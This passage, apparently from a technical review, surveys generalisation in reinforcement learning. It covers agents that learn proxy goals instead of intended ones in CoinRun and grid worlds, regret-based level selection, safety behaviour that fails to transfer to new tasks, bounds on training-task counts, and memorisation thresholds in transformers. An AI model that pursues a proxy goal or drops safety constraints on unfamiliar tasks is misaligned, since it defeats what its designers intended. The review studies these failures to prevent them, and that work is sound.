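$$\max_{c}\left[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c) - J(\pi, c)\right]$$

as small as possible, where the bracket is the policy's regret in level $c$. In the example, the proxy policy has a worst-case regret of 1, a hundred times the tolerance. It doesn't matter how rare the revealing levels are, because this objective takes no average.

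Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both halves of this comparison in general, for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the share of revealing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in training pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. However, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

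The second proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy can then be the best in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mix of levels. If the agent can't see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

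The first result shows only that training for average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Whether this happens depends partly on which goal the network learns more easily. In one of the grid worlds, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that usually lies on a dish. The dish appeared in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese in only one. When the experimenters reduced the dish to one layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few levels that separated the cheese from the dish.

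Minimising regret is different from maximising reward in the worst level. A method that selects levels with low reward can select unsolvable ones, from which the agent learns nothing. These levels have zero regret, because even the best policy earns nothing there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested selection by low reward in mazes where the cheese was unreachable in about 18% of the ordinary levels. For most training mixes, about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable.

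### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two objectives in three grid worlds, varying the share of revealing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training drew new levels from a fixed mix. The researchers then tested the agents on revealing levels.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of revealing levels needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
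| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on revealing ones, so they had learned to play the game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

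The regret-based methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. One of them, prioritised level replay, fills the store from the same fixed mix that ordinary training uses. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting place, so it can make many similar levels once it has found a revealing one.

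Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The experimenters used the highest return the agent had achieved there. For comparison, they also used a program that solved each level exactly, which would not be possible in most environments.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods led to the right goal when 1% of levels were revealing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three grid worlds, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing. But runs took about twice as long as ordinary training in the two cheese environments.

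Longer ordinary training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, with 1 revealing level in 1,000, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued beyond 200 million steps. This fits the theory, because longer training should reduce the tolerance. But with rarer revealing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

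### Where the regret-based methods failed

The theorem assumes a method that can find the levels with the highest regret, but the methods tested often could not. Each failed when the share of revealing levels fell below some threshold, except ACCEL with exact regret, which failed only when there were none. Prioritised level replay cannot store a level that it never draws, and in the main experiments ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When the experimenters let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, agents learned the right goal even when the original mix contained no revealing levels.

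A worse failure occurred in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did less well than ordinary training when it relied on the practical estimate of regret. The revealing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance. If the agent has never done well in a level, its best past return is low, and so is its estimated regret. The method then passes over the levels the agent most needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater flexibility made this worse because it could follow the faulty estimates further.

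When the experimenters kept the walls of one maze fixed and moved the cheese from cell to cell, some agents also failed to reach it in certain cells, though they did well elsewhere.

### Why safe behaviour may be harder to carry over

An agent can also pursue the right goal on a new task but drop a precaution it took in training. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this happens partly because the safe way to do a task depends on its details in a more complicated way than the quickest or most efficient way does. Their agents learn by imitating a teacher, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning.

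Their theory concerns a simple control problem, similar to the one that Song and colleagues used to study irrelevant features. In one dimension, the state $x$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ a disturbance. The controller pays a cost of $q x_t^2 + r u_t^2$ at each step. The number $q$ defines the task by setting how much it matters to keep the state near zero. In both versions of the problem, the controller takes the action $u_t = -k x_t$ for some strength $k$. An ordinary controller minimises the average cost when the disturbances are random. A safe controller minimises the cost under the most harmful disturbances of limited total size.

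For $a$ between 0 and 1 and small enough $q$, the safe strength follows from a formula in their proof:

$$k_{\text{safe}} = \frac{b q}{r(1-a)}.$$

For example, let $a = 0.1$ and $b = r = 1$. If the task changes from $q = 0$ to $q = 0.05$, the safe strength rises from 0 to 0.056, more than 11 times as much as the standard solution for the ordinary controller, which rises from 0 to 0.005.

This is because random pushes almost vanish within a step when $a$ is small, so the ordinary controller has little to correct in any task. The safe controller has to counteract the most harmful disturbance, which is a steady push in one direction, and how strongly it should do so depends heavily on $q$.

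The general theorem compares Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the controller for a given change in the task, divided by the size of that change. With matrices $A$, $B$ and $R$ in place of $a$, $b$ and $r$, and under several technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues proved that

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \geq \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

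Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the matrices' most important directions line up. With values from the simulations ($\alpha = 0.9$, $\|B\| = 0.5$ and $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$), the factor is about 4.9 when $\|A\| = 0.05$. It is only 0.69 when $\|A\| = 0.35$, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive in that case. The estimated ratio was still consistently above one in the simulations, including those that broke the technical conditions.

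The argument that sensitivity leads to poor generalisation relies on earlier theory, in which functions with a higher Lipschitz constant tend to be harder to learn from examples. If small changes in the task lead to large changes in the right behaviour, learning one task does little to prepare an agent for similar ones.

### Copying safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, which had to fly to a given position. They trained a separate neural network to copy each of three teachers. One teacher ignored safety, another avoided 25 forbidden cubes in the air, and the third had learned to cope with pushes of up to 20% of the aircraft's weight. Each network learned from flights to 30 target positions and was then tested on 10 new ones.

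The other experiment used software for managing customer records. A small language model, LLaMA-3.2 with one billion parameters, copied the actions of a teacher, GPT-5.2, on 24 kinds of task, such as creating an account with a given name and email address, and was tested on six other kinds. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal information or before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The unsafe teacher only completed the task.

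| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The errors measure how much the student's actions differed from its teacher's, on a different scale for each task. For customer records, the error is the percentage of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. For the quadcopter, it is the squared difference between the two sets of rotor commands, relative to the size of the teacher's commands and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 24.81 therefore means the commands typically differed by about 5%, and the errors for the two safe teachers correspond to differences of about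 12% and 14%.

In both experiments, the students copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teachers much less well. A student may differ from a safe teacher without causing harm, and the table does not show how often the quadcopter entered a forbidden cube or how often the language model broke a rule. In the customer-records experiment, a suitable warning worded slightly differently also counted as an error, which may have inflated the figure for the safe student.

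### Whether the right training tasks would be enough

All these failures can be seen as gaps in coverage that the right training tasks would fill. The evidence on wrong goals largely supports this view. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to change the CoinRun agent's behaviour greatly, and the grid-world agents learned the intended goals once 1% to 10% of levels revealed the difference between those goals and the proxies. On this view, a proxy goal is another spurious correlation, and the remedy is to include training tasks where the correlation doesn't hold.

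Designers have to know which tasks to add. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin because they suspected that the agent would learn to run right. A designer who has not thought of the proxy goal has no reason to vary the feature that would expose it, and the existing generator may never vary it by chance. Langosco and colleagues warn that if complex tasks contain many possible proxies, it may be very hard to predict which goal an agent will learn.

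Choosing levels by regret means the designer needs to know less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their training methods no information about what the proxy goal was or which levels were revealing. But they assumed that the agent could train on revealing levels once a method had found them, and that the reward was correct in those levels. The second assumption may fail, because a designer who never imagined a situation is unlikely to have checked the reward in it.

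The reward can also be wrong when a network learns it from human judgements. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons between recorded attempts at small grid tasks. In three of the six tasks, the goal had its usual place or colour in about 90% of the training cases, so some of the data distinguished the goal from that place or colour. Standard training and two existing ways of choosing comparisons still often produced a reward for the wrong feature. An agent that perfectly maximised such a reward would have the wrong goal whichever levels it trained on.

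Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for the comparisons from which the reward model should learn most. In the task where the goal was usually in one place, average return rose from 3.5 to 7.2. The improvement was much smaller in the task where colour was the misleading feature, and all the methods did poorly when the agent had to go to a particular door.

The right training tasks are harder to identify for safe behaviour. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. In a ten-dimensional version of their control problem, a network trained on about 64,000 tasks still had an error on new tasks about 90 times as large for the safe controller as for the ordinary one. However, a more sensitive function normally requires more examples, not an unlimited number, so their theory does not rule out that enough training tasks would work. They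 suggest looking for task representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution.

In the customer-records experiment, the safe teacher had the seven rules in its instructions, while the student had to infer them from the teacher's actions. Slutzky and colleagues also did not test the simpler option of giving the student the rules as well and seeing whether it followed them on new kinds of task.

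## How many training tasks are enough

Measurements of how many training levels are enough range from about 1,000 in simple grid worlds to about 128,000 in the CoinRun study's mazes. Learning theory gives upper bounds on the generalisation gap for a given number of tasks, but for neural networks these are usually too loose to predict how many tasks a new environment will need. Experiments on networks that predict sequences suggest that a network generalises instead of memorising once the number of training tasks passes a threshold. It is less clear that agents trained by reinforcement learning have such a threshold.

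### The error from sampling tasks

Suppose someone fixes a policy before drawing any tasks. Its average return on $n$ random tasks will still differ from its average over the whole distribution, because some draws are luckier than others. If returns lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, c_i) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}[J(\pi, c)] \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

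For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3. The right side is then 0.087 for 200 tasks and 0.012 for 10,000. Because of the square root, fifty times as many tasks reduce the error only about sevenfold. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) starts from a version that also covers unlucky draws, which raises these figures to 0.096 and 0.014. The paper's $n$ counts training episodes, but the same inequality holds for tasks if each task is drawn independently.

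Real gaps between training and test performance are much larger than sampling error. The three-layer CoinRun network collected the coin in 98% of its 500 training levels and 71% of new ones, a gap of 27 percentage points. The sampling error for 500 levels is only 5.5 points. Most of the gap must therefore arise because training chose the policy for its score on those same levels.

Choosing among many policies can make a training score misleading. Suppose a researcher tests 5,000 policies on ten training levels, and each policy has an even chance of solving any given level. About five of them will solve all ten by luck. Any of those five would have a perfect training score but would solve only about half of new levels.

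The formula for a fixed policy does apply to held-out test levels, because training did not use them to choose the policy. Two hundred test levels are enough to be 95% confident that a measured score is at most 0.087 too high. The number of tasks needed for testing is therefore much easier to work out than the number needed for training.

### The cost of choosing a policy

If training chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies, the bound has to hold for all of them at once. With $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies, it becomes

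$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a million policies and 200 tasks, the bound is 0.21, which is still informative. But a network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ policies. The logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so with fewer than about 11 million training tasks, the bound is above 1, the largest possible gap on this scale, and gives no information. In CoinRun, though, 16,000 training levels nearly closed the gap.

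Wang and colleagues also give a version for infinite sets of policies. The gap is at most a complexity term plus a sampling term that shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$. The complexity term, called the Rademacher complexity, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i J(\pi, c_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. In effect, someone tosses a coin for every training level and looks for the policy that does best on the "heads" levels and worst on the "tails" levels. A network that can memorise each level separately can do this very well, so its complexity term is large.

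The networks in the maze study could memorise 1,000 scrambled mazes, so their complexity term must be large, yet they generalised almost perfectly from 1,000 ordinary mazes. The bound has to cover every policy the network could represent, including memorising policies that training does not find.

For smooth environments, Wang and colleagues show that the complexity term is at most proportional to $\beta\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of parameters and $\beta$ measures how sharply the return can change with the parameters. They acknowledge that this bound can be extremely large and does not explain why big networks generalise. In their own simulation, raising the number of parameters about 17-fold, from 65,600 to 1.1 million, roughly doubled the gap, from 0.20 to 0.42. In CoinRun, however, the larger IMPALA network had a smaller gap than the three-layer one, so the number of parameters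 does not reliably predict whether the gap will grow or shrink.

### Bounds with an undefined complexity term

Some bounds describe the complexity of the tasks instead of the network. According to Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{T}) \ln N}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training tasks and $C(\mathcal{T})$ is the complexity of the task distribution. The paper explains $C(\mathcal{T})$ only in words, as a measure of how diverse and complex the tasks are, so nobody can calculate it for a particular game. The paragraph headed "Theoretical Derivation" contains instructions for writing a derivation instead of the derivation itself.

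Estimating the missing factor from a single experiment gives inaccurate predictions for the three-layer CoinRun network. The network had a gap of 33 points at 100 levels. With the factor set to match that gap, the formula predicts gaps of 17 points at 500 levels and 4 at 16,000, but the measured gaps were 27 and less than 2. The gap shrank more slowly than predicted at first and faster later, so an engineer who relied on the formula would have been too confident in an agent trained on 500 levels.

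### How the number grows with the factors of variation

A more useful bound comes from meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to adapt to new tasks. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) describes each task by $d$ numbers, such as the coordinates of a goal or the friction of a floor. Its method estimates the task distribution by placing a small bell curve on each training task and adding the curves. It then trains the agent on tasks drawn from this estimate, including some between the original ones.

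They compare the resulting agent with one that knows the true distribution and acts as well as possible given its uncertainty about the current task. The expected shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the task distribution is. Take the smoothest case, $\alpha = 1$, and ignore the logarithm. Halving the bound then requires $2^{d+2}$ times as many tasks. That is 8 times as many if the tasks vary in one way, 16 times if they vary in two, and 4,096 times if they vary in ten. The constant also depends on $d$, which can make matters worse.

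If nothing is known about how tasks are related, every transition probability and every cost may vary separately. Even a world with 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible costs then needs 480 numbers to describe a task, which makes the bound useless. An earlier bound by Tamar and other researchers shrinks with the fourth root of the number of tasks, whatever the value of $d$, but its constant can grow exponentially with the number of steps the agent plays.

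Far fewer tasks can be enough if the tasks vary in only a few ways that matter. Rimon and colleagues extend their method with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The exponent then depends on the number of those directions instead of on $d$. However, the bound gains two error terms, one from estimating the directions with limited data and one from any variation outside them. Only the first shrinks as tasks are added.

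In their experiment, an agent moves on a plane and has to find a goal hidden on a half circle. Positions and actions are continuous, but the tasks differ only in the goal's angle. The best strategy is to search along the half circle until the agent finds the goal, then go straight there in later attempts. They trained a standard agent, VariBAD, on 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals and tested it on 50 new ones. It failed with 10 training goals and was close to the best possible with 40. A version that also trained on imagined tasks, drawn from an estimated distribution as in the theory, did modestly better with 20 and 30 goals but no better with 10.

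Forty tasks is far fewer than the thousands that agents need in CoinRun. The comparison is rough because the games and algorithms differ, but it fits the claim that the number of ways tasks vary matters more than the number of situations an agent can meet within them.

### Learning from one task when the physics is known

If the designer knows the equations behind the tasks, training on one task may be enough for the agent to handle similar ones. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) consider tasks that differ in a quantity such as gravity or mass. For every step the agent takes in its one training task, their method calculates roughly what would have happened if that quantity had been slightly different.

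Let $c_0$ be the training context and $c$ a nearby one, and suppose the agent moved to state $s'$. The estimated next state in the new context is

$$s' + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0),$$

where $f$ is the known function that gives the next state. A similar correction adjusts the reward. The agent then trains on these altered steps as if it had visited the nearby tasks.

Chapman and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the error in the predicted future reward grows at most with the square of the distance between $c$ and $c_0$. They tested the method on a pendulum with varying gravity, mass, length and target position, and on simulated animals that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. The method usually did about as well as training on real samples from nearby tasks. But for the running cheetah, ordinary training did best at target speeds above 2.6.

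The method needs smooth dynamics, known derivatives and a context that the agent can see. The version that alters recorded steps also needs a deterministic environment. These assumptions are reasonable for a pendulum, but mazes differ in which walls are present, and a small correction to one maze can't produce another. The result therefore offers little help with games like those in Procgen.

### Errors that more tasks do not remove

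All the bounds above, apart from Chapman and colleagues' result, assume that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, drops that assumption. For an agent with shared parameters $\theta$ that also learns task-specific parameters $\phi_i$ for each task $\mathcal{M}_i$, the expected gap is at most

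$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\underbrace{\sqrt{2D(P\|Q)}}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;\mathcal{M}_{1:n})}{n}}}_{\text{environment}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i;\mathcal{M}_i \mid \theta)}}_{\text{adaptation}}\right).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\|Q)$ measures how far the training distribution $P$ is from the test distribution $Q$. As before, $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another.

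Only the environment term shrinks as the number of tasks $n$ grows. The mismatch term does not depend on $n$. The adaptation term is an average over tasks, so adding tasks does not drive it to zero. Liu takes this as the reason meta-reinforcement learning has some error even with unlimited tasks and no mismatch. But the gap could reach zero even if its upper bound does not, and in the half-circle experiment an adaptive agent came close to the best possible score after 40 tasks. For an agent that uses the same policy in every task, the adaptation term is zero.

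The bound is useful only when the mismatch between training and test levels is small. Suppose the coin is always at the far right in training, while test levels place it at the far right or far left with equal probability and are otherwise the same. The divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Rewards in this theory are at most 1 per step, so no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the mismatch term alone passes that limit once the divergence exceeds 0.5. The bound therefore guarantees nothing here, even with infinitely many training levels. This is consistent with the behavior of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin after training on 100,000 levels.

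The mismatch term is also infinite whenever training includes a task that never occurs in the test, even though such training might do no harm. Liu derives a separate bound for agents trained on a broad set of tasks and tested on part of it. Under this bound, adding tasks may not help unless enough of them resemble the test tasks.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of mismatch. In a simulation by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the gap stayed at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 when the starting state was shifted by between 1 and 1,000 units. With shifts of the same size in the dynamics, it grew from 11 to 73,300, because the effect of changed dynamics builds up at every step.

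### A threshold in sequence models

The bounds describe a gap that shrinks smoothly, but experiments on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, suggest that what a network learns can change more abruptly. Transformers are capable of in-context learning, which means they can solve a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network receives up to 16 pairs $(x_j, y_j)$, where $y_j$ is $w^\top x_j$ plus some noise, and predicts each $y_j$ from the pairs before it. In training, $w$ comes from a fixed set of $M$ lists.

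The advantage of this set-up is that the ideal memorising solution and the ideal general solution are both known exactly. The memorising solution compares the examples with the $M$ stored lists and averages the lists according to how well they fit:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any $w$:

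$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ and $y$ contain the examples seen so far, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The memorising solution is better on the training tasks.

With $2^5 = 32$ training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising solution and failed on new tasks. With $2^{10}$ tasks, it was in between. With $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, even though it had seen each training task about 3,900 times and could have lowered its training error further by memorising them.

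Performance changed smoothly between these points. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by giving the network more examples of the same tasks. The extra examples moved the network towards memorising when there were fewer than about $2^{14}$ tasks, and towards ridge regression when there were more than $2^{15}$. They infer from this that the change would become sharp with unlimited examples per task.

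The threshold rose from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ as the length of $w$ increased from 8 to 32. This growth is far slower than the exponential growth in Rimon and colleagues' bound, which shows that such bounds can greatly overestimate what networks need. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

No single number carries over to other models:

- In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100.
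- *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) describes a crossover as the number of tasks goes from 24 to 192.
- *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places the transition at a task-diversity parameter of 1, and finds that the test distribution does not move it.

How widely the tasks are spread matters as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found a separate threshold for this spread.

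### Whether capacity or learning speed sets the threshold

One possible explanation is that the network runs out of capacity to memorise the tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small transformer raised the number of training tasks it needed to generalise, which fits this explanation, but widening their larger transformer made no difference.

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested the explanation on a small transformer. Its input is a series of labelled items followed by one of those items without its label. The transformer can either remember the label from training or find the matching item in the input and copy its label. It memorised when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and copied when it had far more.

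The part of the network that memorises could store every training set they tried, from 500 to 50,000 items, so capacity was not the limit. What mattered was which solution the network learned first. The time needed to memorise grew with the number of items $K$ roughly as $K^{0.7}$, while the time needed to learn copying grew in proportion to the length $N$ of the input. Setting the two equal gives a threshold of

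$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}.$$

The measured exponent was 1.41. This is good evidence for their account in this network, but Nguyen and Reddy say capacity may still matter in other networks.

They also trained about 250 networks near the threshold, identical except for the random seed. Most either learned to copy fairly early or never did. An average over such runs would rise gradually with the number of items, even though hardly any single network fell between these two outcomes.

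Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In simplified notation, the log-odds that a network memorises after $t$ training steps on $M$ tasks are

$$\eta(t, M) = a\,t^{\,b}\,\Delta L(M) - \Delta K(M).$$

$\Delta L$ is the accuracy gained on the training tasks by memorising, $\Delta K$ is a penalty for the extra complexity of memorising, and $a$ and $b$ are constants, with $b$ below 1. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. Later the gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty, and the network then switches to memorising. More tasks raise the penalty, which delays the switch.

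The formula was compared with real transformers on regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn, with three constants fitted for each kind of task. Its predictions of how close a network was to memorising had correlations of at least 0.98 with the measurements.

On this account, the number of tasks needed depends on how long training lasts. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their urn networks slowly drifted back towards memorising, which contradicts the claim by Raventós and colleagues that longer training above the threshold only helps. Wurgaft and colleagues add that the drift could take practically forever if the two solutions are nearly the same. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead hypothesises a critical number of tasks above which a network never memorises, so the question remains open.

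### Looking for the same threshold in reinforcement learning

The threshold results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. All of these transformers make predictions that have no effect on their next inputs, and they receive the right answer every time. A reinforcement learning agent's actions determine what it observes, and it may go a long time without any reward.

Curves of score against number of training tasks cannot show whether there is a threshold for generalization. In CoinRun, the gap between training and test scores closes gradually as the training set grows more than a hundredfold, and the half-circle agent improves over a fourfold increase in training tasks. But scores also changed smoothly in the regression experiments, where the evidence for a threshold came from training for longer on the same tasks.

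A few reinforcement learning results show how longer training affects performance on new levels. With 50 levels of Procgen's Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training, as it would if 50 levels were below a threshold. With 200 levels of Heist, Keshari's agents got much better on the training levels but hardly changed on new ones. A fuller test would repeat these runs with many different numbers of levels, to see whether there is a number above which more training on the same levels keeps improving performance on new ones. It would also report each run separately, because an average could hide a split between runs like the one Nguyen and Reddy found.

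The maze study indirectly supports learning speed over capacity as the explanation, because its agents learned the general rule while they still had room to memorise. Learning speed could also explain why IMPALA needed fewer CoinRun levels than the three-layer network, if IMPALA's design made the general rule easier to find.

Agents can also fail because they never find a reward, as happened on Procgen's single hard levels but not with these transformers. In that case, extra levels may help simply because some are easy enough to learn from, whether or not there is a threshold.

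## Whether a broader or more clustered mix of tasks lowers the risk

An engineer who can use only a limited number of training tasks has to decide how varied to make them. Suppose an agent is learning to balance poles on a cart and can train on 100 poles. If their lengths are spaced evenly between 0.5 and 1 metre, neighbouring poles differ by about half a centimetre, but a 3-metre pole is two metres longer than any in training. If the lengths are spaced evenly between 0.5 and 5 metres, some training pole is within a few centimetres of 3 metres, but each 10-centimetre interval contains only about a ninth as many poles.

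A mix of tasks can also be broad because it contains more clusters or a wider range of difficulty, and the evidence differs for each.

### How often a training set misses a cluster

If a kind of task makes up a share $p$ of the distribution, the probability that a random training set of $n$ tasks contains none of that kind is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a cluster makes up 1% of the task distribution, the chance that a randomly drawn training set misses it is 37% with 100 tasks and 0.7% with 500. The chance falls below 5% at 299 tasks. A distribution made up of 100 such clusters is harder to cover, since a set of 100 tasks misses about 37 of them on average, and a set of 500 still has a roughly 50% chance of missing at least one.

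An in-distribution test may not reveal that the training set lacks a rare kind of task. If that kind makes up 1% of tasks, failing all of them lowers the average score by at most one point in a hundred, and 13% of random test sets of 200 tasks contain none of them. The failure becomes more serious if those tasks are more common after deployment.

One example of a cluster is also unlikely to be enough. A random set of 500 tasks has only about five from a 1% cluster, while agents needed thousands of levels to generalise well in CoinRun. An engineer who knows the clusters can draw a chosen number of tasks from each. Suppose that learning one cluster does not help with another, and that the generalisation gap in cluster $k$ shrinks with the square root of its number of training tasks, $n_k$. The average gap is then proportional to

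$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sqrt{n_k}},$$

which is smallest when $n_k$ is proportional to $p_k^{2/3}$. With 500 tasks and two clusters of 99% and 1%, the rare cluster should get about 22 tasks instead of five. This roughly halves the gap in the rare cluster and widens the gap in the common one by only about 2%. But the engineer can do this only after noticing that the rare cluster exists.

### One policy for clusters that lie far apart

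Even when every cluster is in the training set, a single policy may perform badly on all of them. The problem is clearest in MAML, a meta-learning method that learns one set of starting weights meant to perform well on a new task after a few training steps. If the tasks form distant clusters, there may be no single starting point close to the right weights for all of them.

Vuorio, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Multimodal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, first examined this with simple curves. A network was given five noisy points from a curve and had to predict others. When the curves were a mix of straight lines and sine waves, MAML had a mean squared error of 1.09. Training a separate network for each kind of curve, and specifying which one to use, reduced the error to 0.43. The researchers' own method used a second network to identify the kind of curve from the five points and adjust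 the starting weights to match. Its error was 0.31, even without being given the kind of curve. It may have done better than the separate networks because it could apply what it learned from one kind of curve to the other.

The follow-up, *Multimodal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning via Task-Aware Modulation* (Vuorio, Sun and colleagues, 2019), tested reinforcement learning agents that had to find hidden goals. In Point Mass the agent moves a dot on a plane, in Reacher it controls a three-link robot arm, and in Ant it controls a four-legged robot. The goals came from two, four or six clusters. The agent lost reward at every step according to its distance from the goal, so scores closer to zero are better.

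| World | Goal clusters | One shared starting policy | Policy that identifies the cluster first | Policy trained and tested on one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | 2 | −397 | −136 | −109 |
| Point Mass | 4 | −523 | −209 | −109 |
| Point Mass | 6 | −330 | −169 | −92 |
| Reacher | 2 | −12.0 | −10.0 | −4.3 |
| Reacher | 4 | −13.8 | −11.0 | −4.3 |
| Reacher | 6 | −14.9 | −10.9 | −4.3 |
| Ant | 2 | −761 | −711 | −624 |
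| Ant | 4 | −953 | −904 | −611 |

Identifying the cluster first gave a better average score in every case, and the difference was very large in Point Mass. The last column shows how well an agent can do when it has only one cluster to learn. Much of the difficulty therefore came from having several clusters.

More clusters did not always make the problem harder. In Point Mass, the shared starting policy scored much better with six clusters than with four. Vuorio and colleagues hypothesize that the extra clusters lay between the old ones, which made the clusters less distinct. In Reacher, however, the shared policy scored slightly worse with six clusters.

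The average can also improve without any benefit to the outlying tasks. Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line, with goals at −10 and +10. Its average distance from a goal is 10. Adding a third goal at 0 lowers the average to 6.7, but the two outer goals are as far away as before.

Splitting the training data by cluster can also reduce accuracy. In an image-recognition experiment in the same paper, tasks came from two collections of pictures, and the network was given five labelled examples of each of five classes. One shared MAML network classified 77.8% of new pictures correctly, compared with 73.1% for separate networks. Vuorio and colleagues think the separate networks were likely to overfit to collections with few classes. For a small cluster, the benefit of shared training may therefore outweigh the harm from the compromise.

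### How widely the training tasks have to spread

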